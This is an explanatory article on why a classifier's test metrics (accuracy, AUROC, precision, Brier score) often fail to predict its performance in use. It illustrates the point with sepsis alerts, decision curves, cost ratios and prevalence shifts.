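# Why a classifier's test results often fail to predict its performance in use: the workflow assumptions behind the metrics

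## From a scored test set to an alert that someone acts on

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Some classifiers filter spam, and others pick out fraudulent card payments or hospital patients who are about to deteriorate. Developers usually build one with machine learning, by fitting the program to past cases for which they already know the right answer. They then run it on a test set of past cases that they left out of the fitting, and compare its answers with the right ones to calculate metrics such as accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC. People use these metrics to choose between classifiers.

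In use, the chosen classifier often does worse than the numbers led people to expect, even when nobody made a mistake in the test. The trouble is that each metric suits only some workflows, a workflow being the arrangement of who receives the classifier's output, when, how often, and what they can do about it. The worry is an old one. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, warned that an advantage obtained in "laboratory conditions" might not carry over to real ones. The phrase "implied workflow assumptions" comes from three physicians. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, argued that the standard metrics match real performance only where the workflow meets certain conditions, and that most clinical workflows fail to meet them. (The "most" is their judgement as clinicians; they did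 not count.)

### Scores, thresholds and four counts

Most classifiers produce a score, then a yes or no. One example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a positive prediction and sends an alert to a clinician.

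Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston while no clinician saw its scores. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. Their main analysis counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. Each stay then has one of four possible outcomes, and a table of the four is called a confusion matrix.

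| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (25 or more) | 650 true positives | 3,832 false positives | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 false negatives | 27,070 true negatives | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The sepsis column comes straight from the study. The other column follows from its published specificity of 87.6%, so those two counts could be off by fifteen or so. The basic metrics are all ratios of these cells, with TP, FP, FN and TN standing for the four outcomes:

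- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier got right: (TP + TN) / all = 27,720 / 31,951 = 86.8%.
- Recall, or sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of true cases that it flagged: TP / (TP + FN) = 650 / 1,049 = 62.0%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that were true: TP / (TP + FP) = 650 / 4,482 = 14.5%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flagged by mistake: FP / (FP + TN) = 3,832 / 30,902 = 12.4%. Specificity is 100% minus this.

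The accuracy here is less impressive than it looks, because only 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis and a program that never flagged anybody would score 96.7%. That 3.3% is the prevalence, the share of scored cases that are truly positive.

Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the classifier flagged, but as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, nobody knows the outcome at the time of the prediction. A nurse who has just received an alert needs the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

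All four ratios depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more true cases and more non-cases. The same threshold can also give different results at different sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same Epic model at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own patients. One system needed a threshold of 14 to reach a recall of 60%, and another needed 37.

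Two curves show all the thresholds at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86 for the table above, so a random sepsis stay outscored a random other stay 86% of the time. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, though even women at extreme risk would then appear safe.

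The precision-recall curve leaves out true negatives, which far outnumber the other results when the event is rare. Unlike the AUROC, the area under this curve depends on prevalence. A classifier that guesses at random gets an area roughly equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.3 may be poor in one data set and impressive in another.

### Predictions that repeat

The table treats each hospital stay as a single case, but the model scored every patient every 15 minutes. Some classifiers predict only once. Handler and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts at admission whether a child will leave hospital with a new diagnosis of asthma. Warning systems mostly predict repeatedly, and describing them requires three more terms.

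The event is what the system is meant to predict, such as the onset of sepsis. The prediction window is the future period in which the event is expected to occur if the prediction is positive. The interval is the time between consecutive predictions, which Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) call the "window shift" in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*. For example, a system might predict every hour whether sepsis will begin within the next twelve hours.

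Frequent predictions can give earlier warning. Handler and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts once a day, at midnight, whether an event will happen in the next 24 hours. That system can give at most five minutes' warning of an event at 12:05 a.m. Frequent predictions are also more likely to catch a sign that appears and then fades before the event, such as a brief disturbance of heart rhythm after surgery.

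If a model scores a patient every 15 minutes and has a four-hour prediction window, however, one onset of sepsis falls within the windows of up to 16 predictions, each of which counts separately as a true positive or a false negative. At the University of Michigan, one of the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the median patient received 93 predictions, compared with 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

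Lauritsen and colleagues showed how much these choices can affect test results. They set up sepsis prediction in four ways, using 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital. One set-up made a single prediction per patient, twelve hours before onset (or at a random time for patients who never had sepsis). It had one positive case for every 15 negative ones, and the best AUROC was 0.91. Another made a prediction every six hours with a twelve-hour window. It had one positive for every 750 negatives, the best AUROC was 0.76, and the best area under the precision-recall curve was 0.007, down from 0.47. The patients were the same, but the researchers trained the models afresh for each set-up, so the drop reflects both what the models learned and how the test scored them. No ward could use the set-up with the best results, because nobody knows twelve hours ahead when sepsis will begin.

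This design developed in hospitals but has since spread. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) applies it to fusion reactors, where the event is a disruption, a sudden loss of the hot plasma. The model also makes a prediction at every time step with a fixed window, while the paper evaluates the alarms event by event.

### The same counts in two workflows

Handler and colleagues contrast two programs that show how a metric can assume a workflow. One decides which patients go to intensive care when they enter hospital, so a false negative can send a critically ill patient to an unmonitored bed. The other only raises an alarm when it predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, so a false negative means no more than a missed chance to intervene early. Count-based metrics weight the two misses equally. The contrast is easier to see with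 a single classifier in both roles, such as one that predicts which patients will collapse.

Suppose a hospital lets the classifier assign beds, sending the patients it flags to monitored beds and the rest to unmonitored ones. A false negative then puts a patient who is about to collapse in a bed where nobody may notice, and the classifier has caused the harm. If instead a doctor has already chosen the bed, and the classifier only warns the doctor when it predicts a collapse, a false negative leaves the patient where the doctor put them. The hospital loses a possible benefit but is no worse off than without the classifier.

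Suppose ten patients collapse, and the classifier flags seven of them. Recall is 70% in both workflows, and every other count-based metric is identical too. Suppose also that doctors without the classifier would have put nine of the ten in monitored beds. If the hospital lets the classifier assign the beds instead, that number falls from nine to seven. If doctors keep assigning the beds and the classifier only adds warnings, the nine keep their beds and the tenth may get one. This ignores the effects of false alerts, and it holds only as long as doctors don't start treating the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. The same test result therefore supports rejecting the classifier in the first workflow and using it in the second, and the test set doesn't show which workflow applies.

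Metrics based on counts treat the loss from a false negative as equal to the gain from a true positive, whoever makes the decision. Ordinary metrics therefore work well in some workflows. In another of Handler and colleagues' scenarios, a classifier allocates scarce isolation rooms to patients who may have tuberculosis, and the staff judge all correct predictions equally good and all errors equally bad. For other workflows, Handler and colleagues propose utility-based metrics, which replace the counts with the benefit or harm of each prediction.

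Experimental evidence indicates that it matters who makes the decision, although this evidence concerns chatbots, not classifiers with a threshold. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a randomised trial in which people used large language models to work out what was medically wrong. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors, 83% when given questions written by patients, and 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. When real users talked to the model and then made up their own minds, they were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

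Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points of the gap to assumptions in the test about decisions and outcomes, chiefly that the model's answer is final. They calculated that share by subtraction, so it includes everything the earlier steps did not explain, and they warn that the numbers may not generalise. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and better test questions would not have closed that part of the gap.

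### Four ways a correct test can mislead

Even when its test results are correct, a classifier can perform disappointingly in use for four reasons. Cases may be rarer in use than in the test. The test may count cases in a different unit from the one people in the workflow deal with. Some alerts may be worth more than others. The data and outcomes may also change after launch.

The effect of rarity is the easiest to show with numbers, and it isn't limited to medicine. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested language models on finding signs of bad design in automation scripts on the code-hosting site GitHub. The benchmark had 1,710 cases, half of them positive. One model found 620 of the 855 positives and wrongly flagged 81 of the 855 negatives, for a precision of 88%. If those two rates held but only one case in twenty were positive, the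 model would flag about 73 of every 100 positives and 180 of every 1,900 negatives, and its precision would be 29%. Precision would fall because there would be more negatives to flag wrongly for each positive, and Bayes' rule gives the exact precision for any share of positives.

One in twenty is a realistic rate of positives in at least one field. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) deals with a live stream of satellite radar images that has this rate, where the task is to spot waves that travel beneath the sea surface. The paper proposes reporting a classifier's performance in three settings: on a balanced test set, on a test set with 5% positives at the same threshold, and after launch, once experts have checked the live detections. The gap between the first two figures shows the effect of having fewer positives, and the third also reflects every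 other difference between testing and use.

Changing the unit of evaluation can lower the metrics just as much, even when the patients, scores and threshold stay the same. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each hourly prediction instead of counting each stay once, precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Both sets of figures are correct, but a clinician who receives alerts hour after hour experiences something closer to the lower ones. Handler and colleagues observe that a shorter prediction window is less likely to contain the event, so shortening the window also makes the event rarer.

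Choosing the right unit to count does not determine how useful an alert is. The midnight prediction that comes five minutes before the event is a true positive whether one counts predictions or events, but it may not help anyone. A fifth correct alert about the same patient is also a true positive, but the nurse already knows by then. No stored data set records whether an alert would be useful, so somebody has to ask the people who will get the alerts.

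Changes after launch are different because the classifier itself may cause them. Wong and colleagues describe how this could happen with sepsis alerts. In their records, a patient counts as having sepsis only if, among other things, clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, after which the patient meets the definition and the alert is recorded as correct. Measured accuracy would then rise even though the model had not become better at predicting sepsis. They checked for this and found that the rate of recorded sepsis at their four sites had stayed in line with earlier years. However, those sites had already been getting alerts from an older version of the model, so the switch changed little for staff. A hospital turning on sepsis alerts for the first time can't assume that its rate will stay stable too.

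## The decision that each standard metric assumes

Even if the data and recorded outcomes stay as they were in the test, a hospital choosing between two classifiers has to decide how much worse it is to miss a case than to send a false alert. Usually, one classifier misses more cases and the other sends more false alerts. Any metric that ranks the two weights these errors relative to each other, so whoever chooses the metric also chooses the weighting, often without noticing.

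### A price for each error

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple cost model, which goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings, to work out the rate behind each common metric. Acting on a positive prediction, say by giving antibiotics or doing a biopsy, has the same cost whether or not the prediction was right. Failing to act on a true case has a larger cost. The cost ratio, c, is the first cost divided by the second, so it lies between 0 and 1.

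If acting costs 1 unit and leaving a true case alone costs 20, then c is 0.05. A false positive wastes 1 unit. A false negative loses 19, because acting would have cost 1 unit anyway. Dividing both by 20 gives a price of c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative. With p for the prevalence and FPR for the false-positive rate, the average loss per scored case is

loss = c × (1 − p) × FPR + (1 − c) × p × (1 − recall)

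The first term is the share of cases that are false positives times the loss from each one, and the second is the share that are false negatives times the loss from each one.

When c is 1/2, the loss is half the share of cases that the classifier got wrong, so accuracy = 1 − 2 × loss. Anyone who chooses a sepsis model on accuracy is therefore treating a missed case as no worse than a needless alert. At c = 0, false positives carry no weight and only recall matters, while at c = 1 only the false-positive rate does. Few people accept either extreme, which is why papers report such metrics in pairs, but the reader still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

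The cost ratio also fixes the best threshold. Flagging a case that has probability q of being positive costs c × (1 − q) on average, and leaving it costs (1 − c) × q, so flagging has the lower average cost whenever q is greater than c. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies (for example, 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out positive), the best threshold is c. A hospital that acts on a calibrated risk of 5% or more is implicitly treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alert.

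### Net benefit, with two classifiers

Suppose a hospital has to choose between classifiers A and B, which each give only a yes or a no. The prevalence is 5%. A has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and B has 0.90 and 0.10. In 10,000 cases, 500 of them positive, they would do this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 450 |
| False negatives | 200 | 50 |
| False positives | 190 | 950 |
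| True negatives | 9,310 | 8,550 |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 61.2% | 32.1% |

A is clearly more accurate than B. B is even less accurate than a program that never flags anybody, which would score 95%. But B finds 150 more of the 500 true cases, and whether that is worth 760 more false positives depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false positive.

Net benefit puts the price into the metric. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the false positives weighted by how much each one matters, per case scored:

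net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the lowest risk at which a person would want to act. *Decision curve analysis*, a methods paper on net benefit, explains that t determines both which patients a risk model flags and how much weight false positives get. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. For this doctor t is 10%, which means the doctor regards missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

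At a threshold of 5%, each false positive counts for 1/19 of a true positive. A's net benefit is 0.030 − 0.019/19 = 0.029, and B's is 0.045 − 0.095/19 = 0.040. The unit is true positives, so B is as good as a classifier that finds four sick patients in every 100 with no false alerts at all, and A is as good as one that finds 2.9. The order has flipped. (Net benefit is the same cost model in other units: it equals p − loss/(1 − c), with t as the cost ratio.)

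B produces 760 more false positives than A and 150 more true positives, or about five extra false positives for each extra true positive. The order of the two classifiers therefore reverses again at a threshold of 16.5%. B is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than about five false alerts to find one more case.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, next to the curves for acting on everyone and acting on no one. Vickers and a colleague introduced it in 2006. For A and B, the best policy below a threshold of about 0.6% is to flag everybody, since a miss is then so much worse than a false alarm that even B misses too many. B is best from there to 16.5%, and A from 16.5% to 61.2%. Above 61.2% it is better to flag nobody. That last limit is A's precision, because acting on a classifier's positives beats doing nothing exactly when its precision is higher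 than the threshold. So a precision of 14.5%, like that of the sepsis model in the previous section, would be poor if doctors would act only on a risk of at least 50%, and quite good if they would act on a risk of 5%.

Only the part of the curve that covers reasonable thresholds matters. Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous tumour. Urologists usually biopsy all such men. The curve stops at 20% because they think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy, and the prediction model does better than the alternatives at every threshold shown except those below 2 or 3%. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing any dangerous cancers. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are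 reasonable, but Vickers and colleagues argue that a person who can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low couldn't use the model anyway.

### The price hidden in the AUROC

Calculating the AUROC requires no threshold and no explicit weighting of false positives against false negatives. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) showed that, if thresholds are chosen to minimize loss, the AUROC still implies a weighting, which depends on the classifier being tested.

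Take a calibrated model and go through the test cases one at a time. For each case, treat its score as the cost ratio and work out the model's loss at the best threshold for that ratio. Then average all these losses. With M for the average, the result is

AUROC = 1 − M / (2p(1 − p))

A higher AUROC therefore means a lower average loss. But the average covers many cost ratios, and the weight on each ratio depends on how often the model gives the corresponding score, so the weights can differ between two models that score the same patients differently.

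Suppose 5% of patients are sick. One calibrated model splits patients into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 8%. Another gives 90% of patients a risk of 1% and the other 10% a risk of 41%. Their average losses are 0.0325 and 0.0115, so the formula gives AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.88, which match the results of comparing pairs of patients directly. The first AUROC comes from treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alert for half the weight in the average loss, and 11.5 times as bad for the other half. The second comes from treating a miss as 99 times as bad for 90% of the weight and about 1.4 times as bad for the rest. But the harm of missing a sick patient can't depend on which software the clinic bought. Hand likens comparing models this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the one with the bigger number taller.

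In that example the ranking is still right, because the second model is at least as good however false positives and false negatives are weighted. The ranking can be wrong when each model is better at some weightings, so that their ROC curves cross. Hand expects this to be common, since people tend to compare classifiers that perform about equally well. In an earlier comparison that he cites, one classifier beat the others throughout on only one of ten data sets.

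Hand's replacement, the H measure, averages the loss with the same weights for every classifier. In the 2009 version, the weights peak where the two errors are equally bad. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) recommends a peak at the prevalence instead, so that misses count for more when the event is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the weights peak where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alert. Both versions are defaults for people who have no view on the weights, and Hand would rather researchers chose their own.

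Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on everyone using the best threshold, an assumption they call "overly optimistic". A user may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on one data set may not be the best on the next. They instead assume that the user sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen test case, regardless of the cost ratio. The expected loss is then again a linear function of the AUROC, but the weights on the cost ratios are the same for every model.

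Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the algebra. They object that if the threshold isn't going to depend on the cost, one might as well use the single threshold that is best for the average cost. They also point out that using a random case's score as the threshold makes flagging 1% of people as likely as flagging 90%. For a disease that affects one person in two million, nobody would consider flagging 90%. This seems right, at least when somebody chooses the threshold deliberately. Flach and colleagues are also right that people often choose badly, but it doesn't follow that they choose at random.

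### When the number of alerts is fixed

The AUROC makes more sense where somebody decides in advance how many cases to flag. Hand shows that if every share of the population, from none to all, is equally likely to be the share flagged, the average recall is p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC, where p is the prevalence. For the sepsis model tested near Boston, with a prevalence of 3.3% and an AUROC of 0.86, the average is 85%. At the recommended threshold, which flagged 14% of stays, recall was 62%. The average is higher because it includes flagging most of the hospital's patients, which no hospital would do.

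If the number is known, precision among the top K is a better choice. K is the quota, such as the 200 tax returns that an audit team has time to examine, and the metric is the share of the K highest-scoring cases that are truly positive. Here the price of errors drops out altogether. With P true cases in the data and TP of them among the K, there are K − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives, so the total cost is

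c × (K − TP) + (1 − c) × (P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

Only TP on the right-hand side differs between classifiers, so the classifier that puts the most true cases into the top K is best at any cost ratio. Recall among the top K gives the same ranking. Calibration doesn't matter, because only the order of the scores determines which cases are in the top K.

This works only if there really is a quota, and if at least K cases are worth acting on. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics to the patient in front of her isn't choosing her from a list, and doesn't treat her differently because the next patient is sicker. (Where the quota comes from staff time, alerts compete with each other in ways that a later section takes up.)

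### The Brier score and the prices nobody would accept

When a model outputs a probability, the Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The score reflects both ranking and calibration, and it is also an average of losses. If users always set their threshold to the cost ratio c, the Brier score is twice the average loss over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Log loss puts more weight on cost ratios near 0 and 1.

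Weighting all cost ratios equally puts half the weight on ratios above 1/2, where a false alert is worse than a miss. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) illustrates the possible effect with a hypothetical cancer that spreads to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. If the spread is missed, the cancer comes back, while unnecessary treatment does little harm. One test catches 95% of the patients with spread but wrongly flags half of the others. A second test wrongly flags only 5% of patients without spread but catches just half of those with it. A sensible surgeon would choose the first.

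Lower Brier scores are better, so the Brier score ranks the two tests in the wrong order, with 0.41 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The AUROC is 0.725 for both. At a 5% threshold the net benefit is 0.169 for the first test and 0.098 for the second, which is also lower than the 0.158 from operating on everyone. Assel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two miscalibrated models. The one that overestimated risk had the worse Brier score but the higher net benefit at 5%, because overestimating is the safer mistake in this setting. They accept the Brier score as a general measure of predictions, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building a model, but they object to using it to decide which test doctors should adopt.

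Flores and colleagues reply that the fault is in the range of the average, and that the remedy is to shorten it. Their bounded Brier score covers only the cost ratios between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, which people who know the decision have to supply. Calculating it is easy. One moves every prediction below a up to a and every prediction above b down to b, does the same to the true outcomes, takes the mean squared error of each set against the real outcomes, and subtracts the second from the first. (Dividing by b − a gives an average for the range.)

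With limits of 5% and 20%, the bounded score ranks Assel and colleagues' two tests correctly, giving 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one. Other rows of this rerun are less convincing. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse ordinary Brier score than one that underestimates risk, which reverses the original finding and shouldn't happen in a simulation of a million patients. But the figures for the two binary tests are sound, because they follow directly from the loss formula.

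The same thing happens with classifiers A and B. If we treat their answers as probabilities of 0 and 1, A has a Brier score of 0.039 and B has 0.100, so A looks far better. But for cost ratios between 2% and 10%, the bounded scores are 0.040 for A and 0.021 for B, so B looks better.

Flores and colleagues also tried the idea on real records, predicting breast cancer in women who might take tamoxifen to prevent it. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes the drug, proposing 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models, one of them trained for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model had the best score, about 18% lower than the rest. This is one data set and a narrow range, but doctors would use the model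 within that range.

The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Assel and colleagues would calculate net benefit at each reasonable threshold, and they argue that having several numbers complicates matters only if the ranking of the models changes within that range. Flores and colleagues want a single average for decisions where the right threshold is uncertain. They argue against averaging net benefit itself, because it holds the value of a true positive fixed while the threshold changes. If patients agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the treatment is, it makes more sense to fix the harm of a miss and vary the harm of treating. Both approaches need someone who understands the decision to supply the range of thresholds.

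Even a suitable Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that predicts the prevalence, p, for everybody scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 at a prevalence of 20% but only 0.0475 at 5%. Lower scores are better, so a useless model can look good when the event is rare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends comparing scores only within one population, against that baseline, and reporting them alongside measures such as net benefit.

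### What researchers report

To see which of these metrics researchers use, Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (machine learning in health). A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each paper, picked out those with binary classifiers and marked which metrics from a list they used. A stronger model then checked the selected papers, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

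Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL, where 78.8% reported AUROC. Scores such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

The figures for accuracy and AUROC look reliable, since both metrics are easy to spot in a text and the hand checks agreed. The count for the Brier score is less certain. The form that Haiku filled in listed only mean squared error, which has the same formula but which some papers use to train a model rather than to judge it. The conclusion by Flores and colleagues that researchers mostly use metrics that don't fit the decisions their classifiers are for also depends on what those decisions are. The stronger model's reading suggested that most of them concern one case at a time, without a quota, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary of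 the survey because it took more complex reasoning to judge. So it is well established that accuracy and AUROC are the dominant metrics, but only plausible that they are usually the wrong choice.

### What the cost model itself takes for granted

One of the cost model's own assumptions about the workflow is that the prevalence, p, is the same in use as in the test. If p changed, so would every loss in this section. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem together with error costs.

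Another assumption is that people use the best threshold for their costs. With a calibrated model that is easy, because the threshold follows from the cost ratio. If the scores are too high or too low, a doctor who means to act at a 5% risk acts at some other risk, and gets less benefit than she could have. So a model can rank patients better than its rival and still be worse to use. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two prostate cancer models, one with an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, the other with an AUROC of 0.61. A urologist can't tell from the AUROCs alone which one to use.

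The model also assumes that every false positive does the same harm, that every false negative does the same harm, and that these harms add up. Hand and Anagnostopoulos list these assumptions among its simplifications, because harms may differ from case to case and may not be additive. A true alert counts in full even if it comes too late, and the harm of a false alert may depend on how many came before it. B flags 1,400 of the 10,000 cases and A flags 490. B's lead at a 5% threshold holds only if staff respond to the last of those 1,400 alerts as carefully as they did to the first.

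## Rare events: why most alerts can be false

When one case in 20 is positive, classifier B sends about two false alerts for every true one. If only one in 200 were positive, 10,000 cases would include 50 positives, and B would flag 45 of them along with 995 of the 9,950 negatives. Staff would then get about 22 false alerts for every true one, even though B's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both populations.

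### Precision at any prevalence

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any prevalence. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for the prevalence. True positives make up r × p of all cases, because a share p of the cases are positive and the classifier flags a share r of those. False positives make up f × (1 − p). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

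The language model that looked for faults in GitHub automation scripts reached its 88% precision on a balanced benchmark, with a recall of 72.51% and a false-positive rate of 9.47%. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* uses the formula to estimate a precision of about 46% if only 10% of cases were positive. The paper goes no lower, but the formula works at any prevalence. For every 100,000 cases, the two rates would produce these alerts:

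| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36,257 | 4,737 | 88.4% |
| 10% | 7,251 | 8,526 | 46.0% |
| 1% | 725 | 9,379 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 9,464 | 0.8% |

The rows for 1% and 0.1% are calculations from the study's two rates, not results of the study.

Between the last two rows, the fault becomes ten times rarer, but the number of alerts falls only from about 10,100 to 9,500. Nearly all the alerts come from negative cases, and the number of negative cases barely changes. Someone who monitored only the number of alerts would therefore see little sign that the fault had become rarer.

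Prevalences this low are common in some fields. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) reviewed 73 datasets and defined its rarest group as those in which events make up less than 1% of the data. About 41% of the naturally rare datasets fell into this group, including records of credit card fraud and of paper breaks at a mill. The datasets were chosen for their rare events, so that share doesn't show how often classifiers in general face such low prevalences.

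Writing the rule in odds makes it easier to see what would help. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25.

odds that an alert is true = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The ratio r/f, known as the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the classifier flags a positive case than a negative one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, calculates how large this ratio must be. At a prevalence of 1%, p/(1 − p) is 1/99, so the ratio must be at least 99 for half or more of the alerts to be right. The paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, in a Florida county with a prevalence of 17.3%. These figures give a precision of 47%.

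The GitHub model's ratio is 7.65. To reach 99 at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.47% to 0.73%. Even if the model found every fault at its current false-positive rate, the ratio would be only 10.6, and precision at 1% prevalence would still be under 10%.

### Why recall and the AUROC don't show the problem

Adding a million more negatives of the same kind to a test set doesn't change recall, the false-positive rate or the AUROC, because none of them depends on the ratio of negatives to positives.

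The AUROC also gives very little weight to the thresholds needed for rare events. The horizontal axis of the ROC plot is the false-positive rate, from 0 to 1, so all the thresholds with a rate under 1% sit in the leftmost hundredth. A classifier that gives its highest scores to 1% of the negatives, then ranks every positive above the remaining 99%, has an AUROC of 0.99. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision can't exceed about 9%, because any threshold that flags the positives also flags that 1% of negatives.

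Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reported similarly high scores for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms can use to screen messages for fraud and abuse. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and paid for the study, which covered six kinds of harm, such as romance scams and bullying. About half of the English messages were harmful. Across the six kinds of harm, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 and the precision between 96% and 100%.

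For three of the six, the filter flagged no harmless messages. But there were fewer than 120 harmless English messages for each kind, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate reaches 3.2%. Tuzhykov therefore also calculates a cautious precision, using the low end of the interval for recall and the high end of the interval for the false-positive rate. If 1% of messages were harmful, this precision would be between 8% and 20%.

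The true figure may well be better. Across all six kinds, the filter flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones, which would give a precision of about 41% at that prevalence. The test is too small to settle the question, because measuring a very low false-positive rate takes far more harmless cases. According to Tuzhykov, the vendor's documentation gives no false-positive rate for harmless text.

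### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Bayes' rule works for a single score as well as for an alert. The odds that a case is positive are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by how much more common its score is among positives than among negatives. If the prevalence changes and nothing else does, only the prior odds change, so anyone who knows the old and new prevalence can convert the probability:

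new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a model calibrated on a balanced test set gives a case a score of 0.99. The odds that the case is positive are then 99 to 1, up from prior odds of 1 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds are 1/99, so the new odds are 99 × 1/99 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.90 becomes 8%, and a score of 0.50 becomes 1%.

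The threshold has to change too. If a hospital uses the same model at a prevalence of 1% and wants to act on any risk of 5% or more, it needs a threshold of 0.84 on the uncorrected scale. Leaving the threshold at 0.05 would trigger alerts for patients whose real risk was as low as about one in 1,900.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC and the precision at any given recall stay the same. The hospital gets risk estimates that match actual rates and a threshold that reflects the consequences of its errors, but its classifier is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

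*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) is the most direct test of what happens without a correction for prevalence. It covers 30 tasks in which a neural network classifies medical images, and varies the gap between the prevalence during development and the prevalence in use. As the gap grew, the scores could become badly miscalibrated, the chosen threshold could end up far from the best one, and the validation metrics could become a poor guide to performance in use. The paper's remedy is to estimate the prevalence at the new site and adjust the trained classifier to it, which requires no newly labelled images. Across the 30 tasks, this led to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice.

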